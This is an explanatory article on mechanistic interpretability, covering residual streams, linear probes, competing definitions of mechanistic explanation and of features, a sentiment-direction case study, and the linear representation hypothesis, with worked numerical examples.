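# Mechanistic interpretability: what counts as interpreting a neural network, and why linear probes can read one

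## Background: activations, directions and linear probes

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network does by describing the representations and computations inside it. Most of the work now concerns transformers, the type of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer is a long series of arithmetic operations, and anyone who has a copy of one can print out every number in it, but the numbers aren't labeled. A linear probe is one of the simplest tools for labeling them. It is a weighted sum of numbers from inside the network, and researchers use it to estimate whether those numbers contain some piece of information, such as "this text is French".

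Some of the numbers in a neural network are *weights*, which are set during training and then stay the same for every input. The rest are *activations*, the intermediate results that the network computes for each input by combining it with the weights. A probe reads activations, but understanding how the network computed them also requires looking at the weights.

### How a transformer computes

A transformer-based language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model computes these probabilities. The model looks up each token in a table called the embedding matrix to get a vector, an ordered list of numbers, which it updates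 layer by layer. After the last layer, it multiplies the final token's vector by an unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Each layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. A standard layer has two parts, an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update as

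hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

where hₗ is the vector after layer l, and h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) is the vector once attention has made its addition. Substituting the same formula for hₗ₋₁, then for hₗ₋₂, and so on down to the embedding h₀, gives a plain sum:

hₗ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + … + (Attnₗ + MLPₗ)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the *residual stream*. They treat it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every component takes its input from the stream through one linear transformation and adds its output back through another. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can also study what each term contributes separately. For instance, the embedding h₀ goes directly to the unembedding,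 and on that path the model can use only the current token to predict the next one. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this term helps with pairs that general grammar rules don't cover, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

Attention is the part that moves information between tokens. Each module contains several heads that work in parallel. A head first multiplies the stream at every token by a matrix to get a short vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers. For each receiving token, it then takes a weighted average of these vectors, with weights that depend on how well a "query" computed at the receiving token matches a "key" computed at each source token. Finally, it multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the receiving token's stream.

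An MLP block works on each token separately. It takes an input vector h and computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, b₁ and b₂ are constant vectors, and σ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. W₁ expands the vector, typically to four times its length, and W₂ shrinks it again. According to Barez and colleagues, MLPs often retrieve factual knowledge and transform features, the structures in activations that carry information.

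The residual stream may have hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, but this is little room for everything it has to carry. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the MLP blocks up to that point have about 100 times as many neurons in total as the stream has dimensions, and all of their output has to pass through the stream.

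Two things complicate the tidy sum. Real transformers rescale the stream before each component takes its input, a step called layer normalisation. For any one input this amounts to multiplying by a number and applying a fixed linear map that neighbouring weights can absorb, so the additive picture survives, but the size of a contribution is only meaningful relative to the rest of the stream. The other complication is recent. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large language models from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes a residual stream widened into several parallel ones:

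Xₗ₊₁ = BₗXₗ + CₗFₗ(AₗXₗ)

X holds all the streams, A combines them into a single input for the layer F, C distributes the layer's output among them, and B mixes the streams with one another. A, B and C depend partly on the current input, so the way an early layer's contribution is mixed before it reaches a later layer varies from text to text.

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) note in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to models with several. They trained a four-stream model with 781 million parameters, set two streams at a time to zero, and then restored one of the pair. When streams 1 and 3 were both zeroed, restoring stream 3 undid 82% of the damage to the model's predictions on average, while restoring stream 1 undid 67%, even though the two held fairly similar representations. It therefore matters which stream a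 probe reads in such a model. The standard formula still describes the models used in most research.

### Neurons, directions and dot products

An activation vector with d numbers is a point in a space of d dimensions, and a *neuron* is one coordinate of that point. A *concept* is a reusable item of information, such as "this text is French", whether or not people have a name for it. In the residual stream, there is no particular reason to expect each neuron to stand for one concept. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix connected to it to match, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour but different neurons. There is more reason to study individual neurons inside an MLP block, because the function σ acts on each coordinate separately and a rotation there would change the result.

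This is why researchers study *directions*. A direction is a fixed vector in activation space. The dot product measures an activation along a direction by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products. If the direction has length 1, the result is how far the activation extends along it. The dot product of two directions of length 1 measures their overlap. It equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular.

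Take a toy network with only two neurons. Suppose that French text adds the vector f = (0.6, 0.8) to the activation, multiplied by how strongly French the text is, and that text about cooking adds c = (1, 0) in the same way. Both vectors have length 1, and their cosine is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6, a large overlap. A French recipe with French at strength 2 and cooking at strength 1 then produces

2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (1, 0) = (2.2, 1.6)

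The first neuron doesn't distinguish French from cooking, since both concepts raise its activation. Measuring along f gives 0.6 × 2.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.6. The true strength of French is 2, and the extra 0.6 comes from cooking, because the two directions overlap. An English recipe with cooking at strength 3 has the activation (3, 0) and scores 1.8 along f, even though it contains no French.

A better choice of weights removes the error. The vector w = (0, 1.25) is perpendicular to c, and its dot product with f is 1. It gives the French recipe a score of 1.25 × 1.6 = 2 and the English one a score of 0, both correct. So the best vector for reading a concept, the *probe vector*, can differ from the vector that the concept adds to the activation, its *representation vector*. If both neurons carry equal and independent random noise, readings with w are a quarter noisier than readings with f, because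 w is longer.

A linear probe consists of this measurement and a threshold that turns it into a yes-or-no answer, for instance "French if w·h is above 1", where h is the activation. In practice, researchers don't know f or c beforehand, so they fit w and the threshold to activations from labelled examples.

### Where probes came from

The name goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), though several groups were fitting classifiers to neural representations of language at about the same time. Alain and Bengio worked on image recognition. They trained a separate classifier, softmax(Wh + b), at each layer of a network to predict the image's class from that layer's activations h. The matrix W has one row of weights per class, and b has one constant per class. With two classes, the formula reduces to a single weighted sum and a threshold.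 They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, because training a probe doesn't change the network.

On ResNet-50, an image network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, the probes' error on held-out images fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last layer measured. Part of this drop may be because the probes on later layers had more inputs. To keep the probes manageable, Alain and Bengio reduced each layer to one number per channel, and the early layers have 256 channels while the last have 2,048. But the error also fell across layers of equal width, for example from 0.77 to 0.51 over the six layers with 1,024 channels.

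Later layers can put information about the image into a form that is easier to use, but they can't add any, because each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output alone. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the raw bytes of an image file. The bytes contain more information, but only the photograph would warn someone of the danger. Linear probes are deliberately weak, so when one succeeds, it shows that the information is present in a form that a weighted sum can pick up.

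Information that a probe can read from a network's activations was not necessarily put there by training. Alain and Bengio probed a small network for recognising handwritten digits before any training, and its random early layers already reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

The idea that directions carry meaning is a little older and comes from word vectors. These are lists of numbers, one per word, that a program learns from which words appear near each other in a large body of text. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that arithmetic on such vectors could complete analogies, for example that king − man + woman gives a vector close to the one for queen. If so, the vector from man to woman is roughly the same as the vector from king to queen, and their shared direction represents gender.

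In *GloVe*, Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) explained why this might happen. In their corpus, "solid" occurs near "ice" 8.9 times as often as near "steam". The ratio is 0.085 for "gas" and 0.96 for "fashion", which is unrelated to either ice or steam. They trained their vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors, plus a constant for each word, approximates the logarithm of how often the words occur together. This objective favours linear structure. Subtracting the equation for "steam" from the one for "ice" shows that the difference between their vectors is a direction along which "solid" measures positive, "gas" negative and "fashion" close to zero.

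Their best vectors answered 75% of the 19,544 questions in a standard analogy test, but this figure overstates how well the method works. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka pointed out in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (2016) that more than half of the test's questions about meaning concern a single relation, between a country and its capital. The scoring also excludes the three words in the question as answers, so a correct answer shows only that "queen" is the nearest of the remaining words. Gladkova et al. built a broader test of 99,200 questions, spread evenly over 40 relations, and GloVe vectors scored 28.5% on it.

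In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) compare the 75% with the later result and conclude that whether one observes linear structure depends on the model, the test data and the relation. The vectors that scored 28.5% on the broad test had scored 80.4% on the standard one, so differences between the two sets of vectors, which were trained on different text, do not explain the gap. Scores differed even more between individual relations. With another kind of word vector, Gladkova and colleagues got 77% of the questions about capitals right and none of those that pair an animal with its shelter, such as fox and den.

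The same doubt applies to a probe that scores highly on one set of examples. The network may also make no use of the information, even though a weighted sum can read it. Probing studies between 2016 and 2019 produced what Barez and colleagues call a rich catalogue of information present in activations, but they urge care about what to conclude from its presence. When does a successful probe show that someone has understood part of the network?

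## Stating the claim: what mechanistic interpretability is and what counts as interpreted

Researchers disagree about what counts as interpreting a network because they disagree about what an explanation of one has to contain. The field began with a demanding standard. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) set out to study InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, neuron by neuron and weight by weight. They proposed to start with the smallest parts, even if that took thousands of hours, while most interpretability research at the time looked for a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour.

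### The circuits programme

The programme rested on three claims:

1. Features are the basic units of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights connect features into *circuits*, which are subgraphs of the network's computation.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. This claim goes by the name of *universality*.

Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative and compared them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. The last of Schwann's claims turned out to be badly wrong.

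Their main example of a feature was the curve detector. InceptionV1 has a family of neurons in an early layer that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. The team gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Four of them concern the images that activate the neurons. When a program adjusts an image to activate a neuron as strongly as possible, curves appear. The photographs that activate the neuron most also contain curves, and artificial drawings of curves activate it only near its preferred orientation. Gradually rotating one of the photographs makes the neuron stop responding and the next one in the family start.

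The other three arguments concern weights. First, the weights leading into a curve detector form a recognisable algorithm. A five-by-five grid of weights connects it to a cruder detector of the same orientation in an earlier layer, and the positive weights in this grid lie along a curve. The curve detector therefore responds when the earlier layer detects short pieces of the curve in the right places. Cruder detectors of the opposite orientation connect to it through negative weights and suppress it. Second, the later neurons that take input from curve detectors respond to shapes such as circles and spirals. Third, the team set all the weights by hand according to this account, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the originals.

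A linear probe for curves would support only claims about which images produce a response. It would not show how the network computes the response or what later layers do with it.

Olah and colleagues wanted interpretability to resemble a natural science, whose claims an experiment can refute. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change after an edit to its weights. This rigour limits scope, because a claim about a circuit covers far less than a claim about the whole network. The team hoped that researchers could eventually break statements about behaviour down into statements about circuits. Even their account of the curve detectors was incomplete, because they did not understand the role of these neurons' many smaller weights.

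Some neurons were harder to interpret because they responded to several unrelated concepts. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons are called *polysemantic*. If two of them each respond to five concepts, the single weight between them could represent any of 25 connections between concepts. This is one reason to define features as directions, which can combine several neurons.

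The team admitted that their evidence for universality was anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a few other image networks. They thought the programme could survive without universality, but researchers would then have to pick a few important models and study each from scratch. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, split the claim into a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, networks tend to reach similar solutions but their features and circuits may differ in detail, while in the strong version the same core features and circuits appear every time. The research they reviewed supported only the weak version.

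### Four paradigms

The same review article sorts interpretability research into four paradigms. Suppose a language model has classified a film review as positive, and someone wants to know why.

- *Behavioural* research treats the model as a black box and compares inputs with outputs. A researcher might replace "great" with "terrible" and record how the judgement changes.
- *Attributional* research estimates how much each part of the input influenced the output, usually from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. It might single out the word "great".
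- *Concept-based* research looks inside the model for a concept that the researcher has chosen. This is where Bereska and Gavves place probes, including one for positive sentiment.
- *Mechanistic* research starts from the model's own features, neurons, layers and connections, and tries to find the computation that turns the review into a judgement.

Concept-based and mechanistic research both study a model's internals, but concept-based research works from the top down and mechanistic research from the bottom up. Bereska and Gavves also give mechanistic research the more ambitious goal of specifying a network's computation completely, if possible "in a format as explicit as pseudocode" (an informal outline of a program). Elhage and colleagues described the same goal in 2021 when they compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

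The boundary is less firm than the four headings suggest. In their review, Bereska and Gavves list probing among the methods of mechanistic interpretability, as a way to observe a network without intervening on it. They explain that most earlier researchers probed for high-level concepts such as parts of speech, whereas mechanistic researchers probe to uncover a computation, and they call this "a nuanced distinction". By that test, two people could train identical probes and be doing different kinds of research. Bereska and Gavves even say that ambition and a concern for AI safety mainly set the mechanistic approach apart. But we can't tell from researchers' aims what a particular result has shown about a network.

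*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Lee Sharkey and colleagues, instead counts concept-based interpretability as one of two approaches within mechanistic interpretability, alongside reverse engineering. In reverse engineering, researchers divide the network into components and then look for the function of each. In concept-based interpretability, they first propose concepts the network might use, then look for components that correspond to them.

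### Narrow and broad meanings

Part of the confusion is historical. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" in use, two technical and two cultural.

In the *narrow technical* sense, research is mechanistic if it explains at least part of the path from input to output through causal mechanisms, described in terms of the network's intermediate representations. This excludes tests of only inputs and outputs, as well as research that only describes activations or their correlations. In the *broad technical* sense, any study of a model's internals is mechanistic.

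The *narrow cultural* sense covers any research from the community that formed around Olah's work and drew many people worried about the risks of advanced AI. Researchers in natural language processing had been studying the insides of language models since about 2016, often with the same methods, and some complained that the newcomers were rediscovering their results. As an example of the odd categories that resulted, Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the newer community. The guide counted activation patching, a way of intervening on activations, as mechanistic, but not the paper that Nanda credited with the technique. As the new label attracted money and students, other researchers adopted it too. This led to the *broad cultural* sense, which covers all interpretability research.

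Some researchers want a definition even narrower than the narrow technical one. In the study of causality, a mechanism is a chain of causes and effects from an initial cause to a final effect. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) note that mechanistic interpretability does not require mechanisms to meet this definition, and they think it should. For them, finding a network's algorithm essentially means finding a complete causal graph that explains how the model will generalise.

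Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that such a standard would exclude most of the field's early work, including its best-known result about language models, the discovery of *induction heads*. After a text like "ABABA", these attention heads find what followed an earlier "A" and help the model predict "B". To meet the stricter standard, researchers would also have to explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it turns what the heads find into a prediction.

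Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, arrive at a similar standard from the philosophy of science. They require an explanation to meet four conditions:

- It is *model-level*, meaning that it explains the network itself. An explanation that relies on a chatbot's written reasoning concerns the larger system that generates text with the network.
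- It is *ontic*, meaning that it refers to things that really exist.
- It is *causal-mechanistic*, meaning that it follows a continuous chain from cause to effect, without unexplained gaps.
- It is *falsifiable*, so evidence could show it to be wrong.

The longer version of *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* uses everyday examples to separate the second condition from the third. "The aether pushed the bottle and the bottle pushed the pen" describes a chain of causes, but there is no aether. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" refers to something real but gives no steps. Correlations also fail. Shark attacks may predict ice cream sales, but only because hot weather affects both.

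Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two ways an explanation can fit a network. It is *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs, and *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. A child who counts on their fingers and one who adds in columns may get the same sums, but a description of one child's method would be wrong about the other's.

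Ayonrinde and Jaburi use an argument from the philosophy of science to address how anyone could know that the features in an explanation are real. Scientific realists hold that the success of physics would be a miracle if its theories were far from true. Likewise, they argue, if an explanation predicts the activations at every layer and holds up when researchers intervene, it would be a strange coincidence if it were wrong. The argument is reasonable, but few explanations pass such a test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that an explanation of a network trained on modular arithmetic might pass, while others do less well when checked layer by layer. They also concede that the statistical tests used in practice may be much too weak.

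Barez and colleagues ask for less in their survey. A mechanistic analysis has to engage with the model's internals and establish a causal claim by intervening on them, but it may leave gaps. Whether a method counts therefore depends on how researchers use it. A probe on its own shows only what someone can decode from the activations, but it can become part of a mechanistic analysis once researchers test its direction by intervention. The definition covers both changing a behaviour through an intervention and precisely identifying the mechanism behind it, though Barez and colleagues add that the first is much weaker evidence.

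### What counts as a feature

Researchers also disagree about the basic unit, the feature. Loosely, a feature is the structure in a network's activations that carries a concept. At least four definitions make this more precise, and they do not all count the same things as features.

**Something people can name.** *Zoom In* defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, a rule that assigns one number to each input. Any linear probe's output would qualify, even if its weights were random. Olah and colleagues therefore define a *meaningful* feature as one that genuinely responds to a property people can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear. This rules out structures that matter to the network but have no human description. Bereska and Gavves object that such structures may well exist. Changing a photograph too slightly for people to notice can make a network misclassify it,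 and some researchers conclude that the network relies on patterns people don't perceive. What people can name also changes with study. Olah and colleagues were at first puzzled by neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse patterns on the other, but later worked out that these neurons help find the edges of objects against a blurred background.

Bereska and Gavves's own definition does not refer to a human observer. They define a feature as a unit of representation that does not break down into simpler independent factors. They build on a test by Engels and colleagues, in which a feature is reducible if it separates into statistically independent patterns or is a mixture of patterns that never occur together. This excludes compounds such as a direction for "French cooking", if French and cooking vary independently. Proving that a feature is irreducible is difficult, because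 someone may always find a decomposition that others missed. The result can also depend on the data, since two concepts may be independent in one collection of texts and closely linked in another.

Following work on sparse autoencoders from 2023, Bereska and Gavves offer an alternative definition of features as the things that a network would assign to individual neurons if it had as many neurons as it needed. This fits the idea that real networks squeeze many concepts into limited space. But the larger network is imaginary, so nobody can inspect it, and the definition doesn't specify its size. It might have one neuron for dogs or, if it were much larger, one for each breed. The definition suits concepts that need only one number, but a position on a circle, which some language models use to represent the days of the week, needs at least two.

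Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space, which may be a direction, a curve or a surface, that predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. This excludes anything that a probe can read but the network does not use. For example, if a probe can read the length of a sentence from a model's activations, but changing this information has no effect on the output, then it is not a feature in this causal sense. Barez and colleagues also warn that a network may represent one concept in several places. A direction that makes a model refuse requests may not be the only representation of refusal, or a full account of it.

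### Four claims of increasing strength

Behind these definitions are four different claims that someone can make about a concept in a network:

1. *Decodable:* a probe can predict the concept from the activations on new examples.
2. *Used:* changing the concept's representation changes the output in the way one would expect.
3. *Described:* researchers know which components compute the concept and which ones turn it into output.
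4. *Complete:* the description accounts for everything that matters to the network's behaviour on a stated range of inputs.

Each claim needs evidence beyond that for the claim before it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw a similar distinction, using three criteria from the philosopher Harding for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and it must be possible for the activations to *misrepresent*. Under the third criterion, inserting activations from a text that has the property into the processing of a text that lacks it should make the network more likely to treat the second text as if it had the property.

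The sentiment of a text makes a good test case, because one group of researchers gathered evidence for the first three claims. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, wrote short film reviews from a template, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it." They took the residual stream at the adjective, a vector a, and fitted a probe that estimates the probability of positive sentiment as

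1 / (1 + e^(−w·a))

where w holds the probe's weights. The probability is above one half whenever w·a is positive.

To test the probe beyond their template, Tigges and colleagues ran ordinary web text through GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. They took words and pieces of words whose readings were in the top or bottom 0.1%, and had GPT-4 label their sentiment. The probe's direction classified 89% of them correctly. This is good evidence that sentiment is decodable, though only for extreme cases, and people made only a cursory check of GPT-4's labels.

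**Does the network use sentiment?** In Pythia-1.4b, a larger model, the researchers swapped the values along the probe's direction between positive and negative texts, which reversed the model's judgement in 86% of the template reviews. On sentences from real film reviews, the swap reversed 17% of judgements, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. Another direction, optimised for its effect on the output rather than for decoding, reversed 54% on the real reviews. The model does use sentiment, but the direction that decoded it best was not the most effective one for changing the model's judgement.

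**Can anyone describe the mechanism?** For the template reviews, Tigges and colleagues traced a circuit of nine attention heads in GPT-2 small. Each prompt ends with "Conclusion: This movie is", and the model has to supply the next word. Some heads copy sentiment from the adjective and the verb to the last occurrence of "movie". Others read it from all three words and write it to the final token, where the model makes its prediction. The model therefore stores a summary of the sentiment at "movie", a word that has no sentiment of its own.

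The circuit doesn't explain everything the model can do, such as handling negation. In phrases such as "don't doubt it", the reading along the probe's direction at "doubt" starts out negative and becomes positive in later layers. The reading flipped in all 27 examples of negation the researchers tried. They suspected MLPs were largely responsible but left the details to future work.

**Is the description complete?** Nine heads that handle one template in a small model are far from a complete account of how language models process sentiment. Completeness is also hard to define. An appendix to the longer version of *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes how one can always explain a network's output on one input by listing every arithmetic operation the network performs. The list leaves nothing out and even amounts to a formal proof that this input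 leads to this output, but it gives little insight and covers only one input. A useful explanation has to be much shorter, so it must leave something out.

How much an interpretation may leave out depends on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a neural network only "at a given scale of precision". A rough account might be enough for steering a model's tone, while a guarantee that the model will never do something dangerous would require a far more exact one. They credit Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher, with the point that someone also has to choose how to measure precision. A claim that an interpretation is complete therefore means little unless it specifies the range of inputs, how error is measured and how much error is allowed.

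### Where the verdicts differ

The table applies the definitions to three stages of the sentiment research. It shows whether each stage would count as mechanistic interpretability.

| Definition | Probe alone | Probe tested by intervention | Circuit of nine heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues: features joined by weights | No, at most a feature | No, at most a feature | Partly, since its parts are heads rather than features |
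| Bereska and Gavves: bottom-up, aiming at full specification | No, concept-based | No, still concept-based | Yes, though far from complete |
| *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*: includes concept-based work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Saphra and Wiegreffe: broad technical sense | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Saphra and Wiegreffe: narrow technical sense | No | Yes, for part of the path | Yes |
| Mueller and colleagues: complete causal graph | No | No | No, since it leaves out negation |
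| Ayonrinde and Jaburi: no unexplained gaps | No | No | Only if its steps match the activations at each layer |
| Barez and colleagues: internals and causal claims | No | Yes | Yes |

The table omits the cultural senses because neither depends on the evidence. In the narrow sense, whether a probe counts depends on who trained it, and in the broad sense everything counts.

The sharpest disagreement is over probes that researchers have tested by intervention. Barez and colleagues consider such work mechanistic because of the intervention. Bereska and Gavves regard manipulating a concept's representation as a natural extension of concept-based research, so for them the intervention does not make the work mechanistic. Both would accept that sentiment is decodable, that the model uses it, and that the experiment does not reveal how the model computes it. The word "mechanistic" in a paper's title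 does not reliably show which of these things the research has established.

The sentiment direction also fits some definitions of a feature more clearly than others. People can name it, and it affects the model's output. Whether anyone could break it down further is less clear. Tigges and colleagues also exchanged readings in two or three dimensions at once, which reversed fewer judgements on real reviews (49% and 39%) than using a single direction did (54%). This doesn't suggest that sentiment needs more than one dimension, but one direction could still blend several independent factors, such as praise for the acting and praise for the plot. The imaginary larger network might have one neuron for sentiment or hundreds.

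Even the weakest claim, that sentiment is decodable, depends on how the network stores sentiment, because the probe can only compute a weighted sum. Bereska and Gavves point out that a network could in principle store its features in an arbitrarily complicated, non-linear form, which such a probe might not be able to read.

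## When a linear readout is possible: the linear representation hypothesis

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the idea that networks store concepts as directions in activation space. Much of the research on probes assumes it. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. The phrase has different meanings in different papers, and under some of these meanings the hypothesis could be true of a concept that no linear probe can read accurately.

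### Storing a concept and reading it

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the hypothesis into two claims. Let z be a list of numbers that gives the strength of every concept in a text, and let f be the network's activation for that text. *Linear representation* is the claim that

f = Az

where each column of the matrix A is one concept's representation vector. The activation is then a sum of these vectors, each multiplied by the strength of its concept. *Linear accessibility* is the claim that there is a matrix B, with one probe vector per column, for which

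Bᵀf ≈ z

with an error below some fixed limit for every concept. Garg and colleagues call the rule that assigns a strength to each text a *feature*, so in their usage a feature exists whether or not any network represents it.

They illustrate the difference with the concepts of cats and happiness. Suppose the two concepts have the representation vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the same as cooking and French in the earlier example. A text with cats at strength 1 and happiness at strength 2 then has the same activation as the French recipe, (2.2, 1.6).

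Using the cat vector as its own probe gives 2.2, more than twice the true strength of 1. The probe vector (1, −0.75) gives the correct reading, 2.2 − 0.75 × 1.6 = 1. The probe vector (0, 1.25), which also worked for French, correctly gives 2 for happiness. Each probe vector has a dot product of 1 with its own concept's representation vector and 0 with the other concept's, so BᵀA is the identity matrix. With more concepts, the entry of BᵀA in row i and column j is the amount that each unit of concept j adds to the reading of concept i. Accurate readings therefore require every off-diagonal entry to be small.

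If a third concept, questions, contributes (0.6, −0.8), the activation is still a sum, so linear representation still holds. But the only vector that gives 1 for cats and 0 for happiness is (1, −0.75), and it gives 1.2 for a question unrelated to cats. No set of probes can read all three concepts exactly, because two neurons allow only two independent readings. Someone who knew that each text contained just one of the three concepts could still identify it by checking which concept's vector the activation is a multiple of, but that check is not a weighted sum. Garg and colleagues point out that researchers have often treated linear representation and linear readout as equivalent, and they prove that the difference affects how many concepts a layer can hold.

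A linear probe can also succeed where linear representation fails. For example, if a concept of strength z produces the activation (z, z²), a probe can recover z exactly from the first neuron. But the activation follows a curve as z grows, so it isn't a multiple of any fixed vector. Counting z² as a second concept would make the representation linear, so the claim depends on what is counted as a concept.

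Even when both claims hold, the representation vectors of different concepts can point in nearly the same direction, and each can be nearly perpendicular to its own probe vector. For example, suppose concept i has the representation vector cᵢ + 3p and the probe vector cᵢ + 3q, where p, q and all the cᵢ are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. Every reading is then exact, but any two representation vectors have a cosine of 0.9, and each has a cosine of only 0.1 with its own probe vector. Garg and colleagues use a construction of this kind to show that a high cosine between two concepts' representation vectors does not mean that the concepts interfere. The construction needs long vectors, which here are about 3.2 times as long as cᵢ. If all the vectors have lengths close to 1 and the readings are accurate, each probe vector must point in almost the same direction as its representation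 vector.

### What researchers have meant by the hypothesis

Lee and colleagues trace the current use of "linear representation hypothesis" to a 2022 paper on superposition by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, who proposed that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. In 2024 Lewis Smith pointed out that this could mean either that every feature a network uses is a direction (the *strong* version) or that some are (the *weak* version). Researchers have found exceptions to the strong version, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. The weak version is much harder to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample wasn't one of the features they meant.

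Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, took a different approach and separated three ideas about a single concept, such as gender:

- *Subspace:* word pairs that differ only in the concept differ by parallel vectors, as in the analogy of "king" and "queen" with "man" and "woman".
- *Measurement:* a linear probe can estimate how probable each value of the concept is.
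- *Intervention:* adding a fixed vector to the activation changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

Park and colleagues proved that these ideas are connected at the last step of a language model, where an activation λ summarises the text so far and each word has an unembedding vector γ. Softmax makes a word's probability proportional to e raised to the power λ·γ. Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" and taking the logarithm leaves

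log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

The right-hand side is the output of a linear probe. If the difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man" is parallel to the difference between those for "queen" and "king", the same direction can be used to read gender for both pairs. A direction found this way may isolate its concept better than a fitted probe's direction does. For example, if French texts were disproportionately about men, a probe fitted to recognise French could pick up on gender, while the difference between an English word and its French translation would not.

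Intervening to change gender alone requires adding a different vector, one that has a positive dot product with the gender direction and a dot product of zero with the direction of every concept that can vary independently of gender, such as capitalisation. The same condition linked the vectors for cats and happiness. The added vector corresponds to the representation vector, and the difference between words to the probe vector.

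**The causal inner product.** Park and colleagues wanted a way to convert between representation vectors and probe vectors. The ordinary dot product between concept directions is unreliable for this because training doesn't determine it. If we multiply all the unembedding vectors by an invertible matrix and all the activations by the inverse of its transpose, every product λ·γ stays the same, and so does every prediction, but the angles between concepts can change. Park and colleagues therefore looked for coordinates in which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. They call the dot product in such coordinates a *causal inner product*. In the example of cats and happiness, we get such coordinates by replacing the activation (2.2, 1.6) with the two correct readings (1, 2). The representation vectors become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each probe vector becomes identical to its representation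 vector.

Nobody has a complete list of a language model's concepts, so Park and colleagues estimated the right coordinates from the vocabulary. They assumed that if one picks a word at random, knowing that it is French, say, reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This led them to the formula

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. The assumption allows many such formulas, and they had no principle for preferring this one beyond its simplicity. Later theory has built on the idea. For example, *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the same change of coordinates.

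Park and colleagues tested the theory on LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, using 27 concepts, 22 of them from the broad analogy test of Gladkova and colleagues. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the differences between paired words lined up with the average difference of the other pairs much better than differences between random words did. The direction from French to Spanish words also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the gender direction did not. When Park and colleagues added a gender vector to the activation for "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word, and at higher strengths "king" dropped out of the top five.

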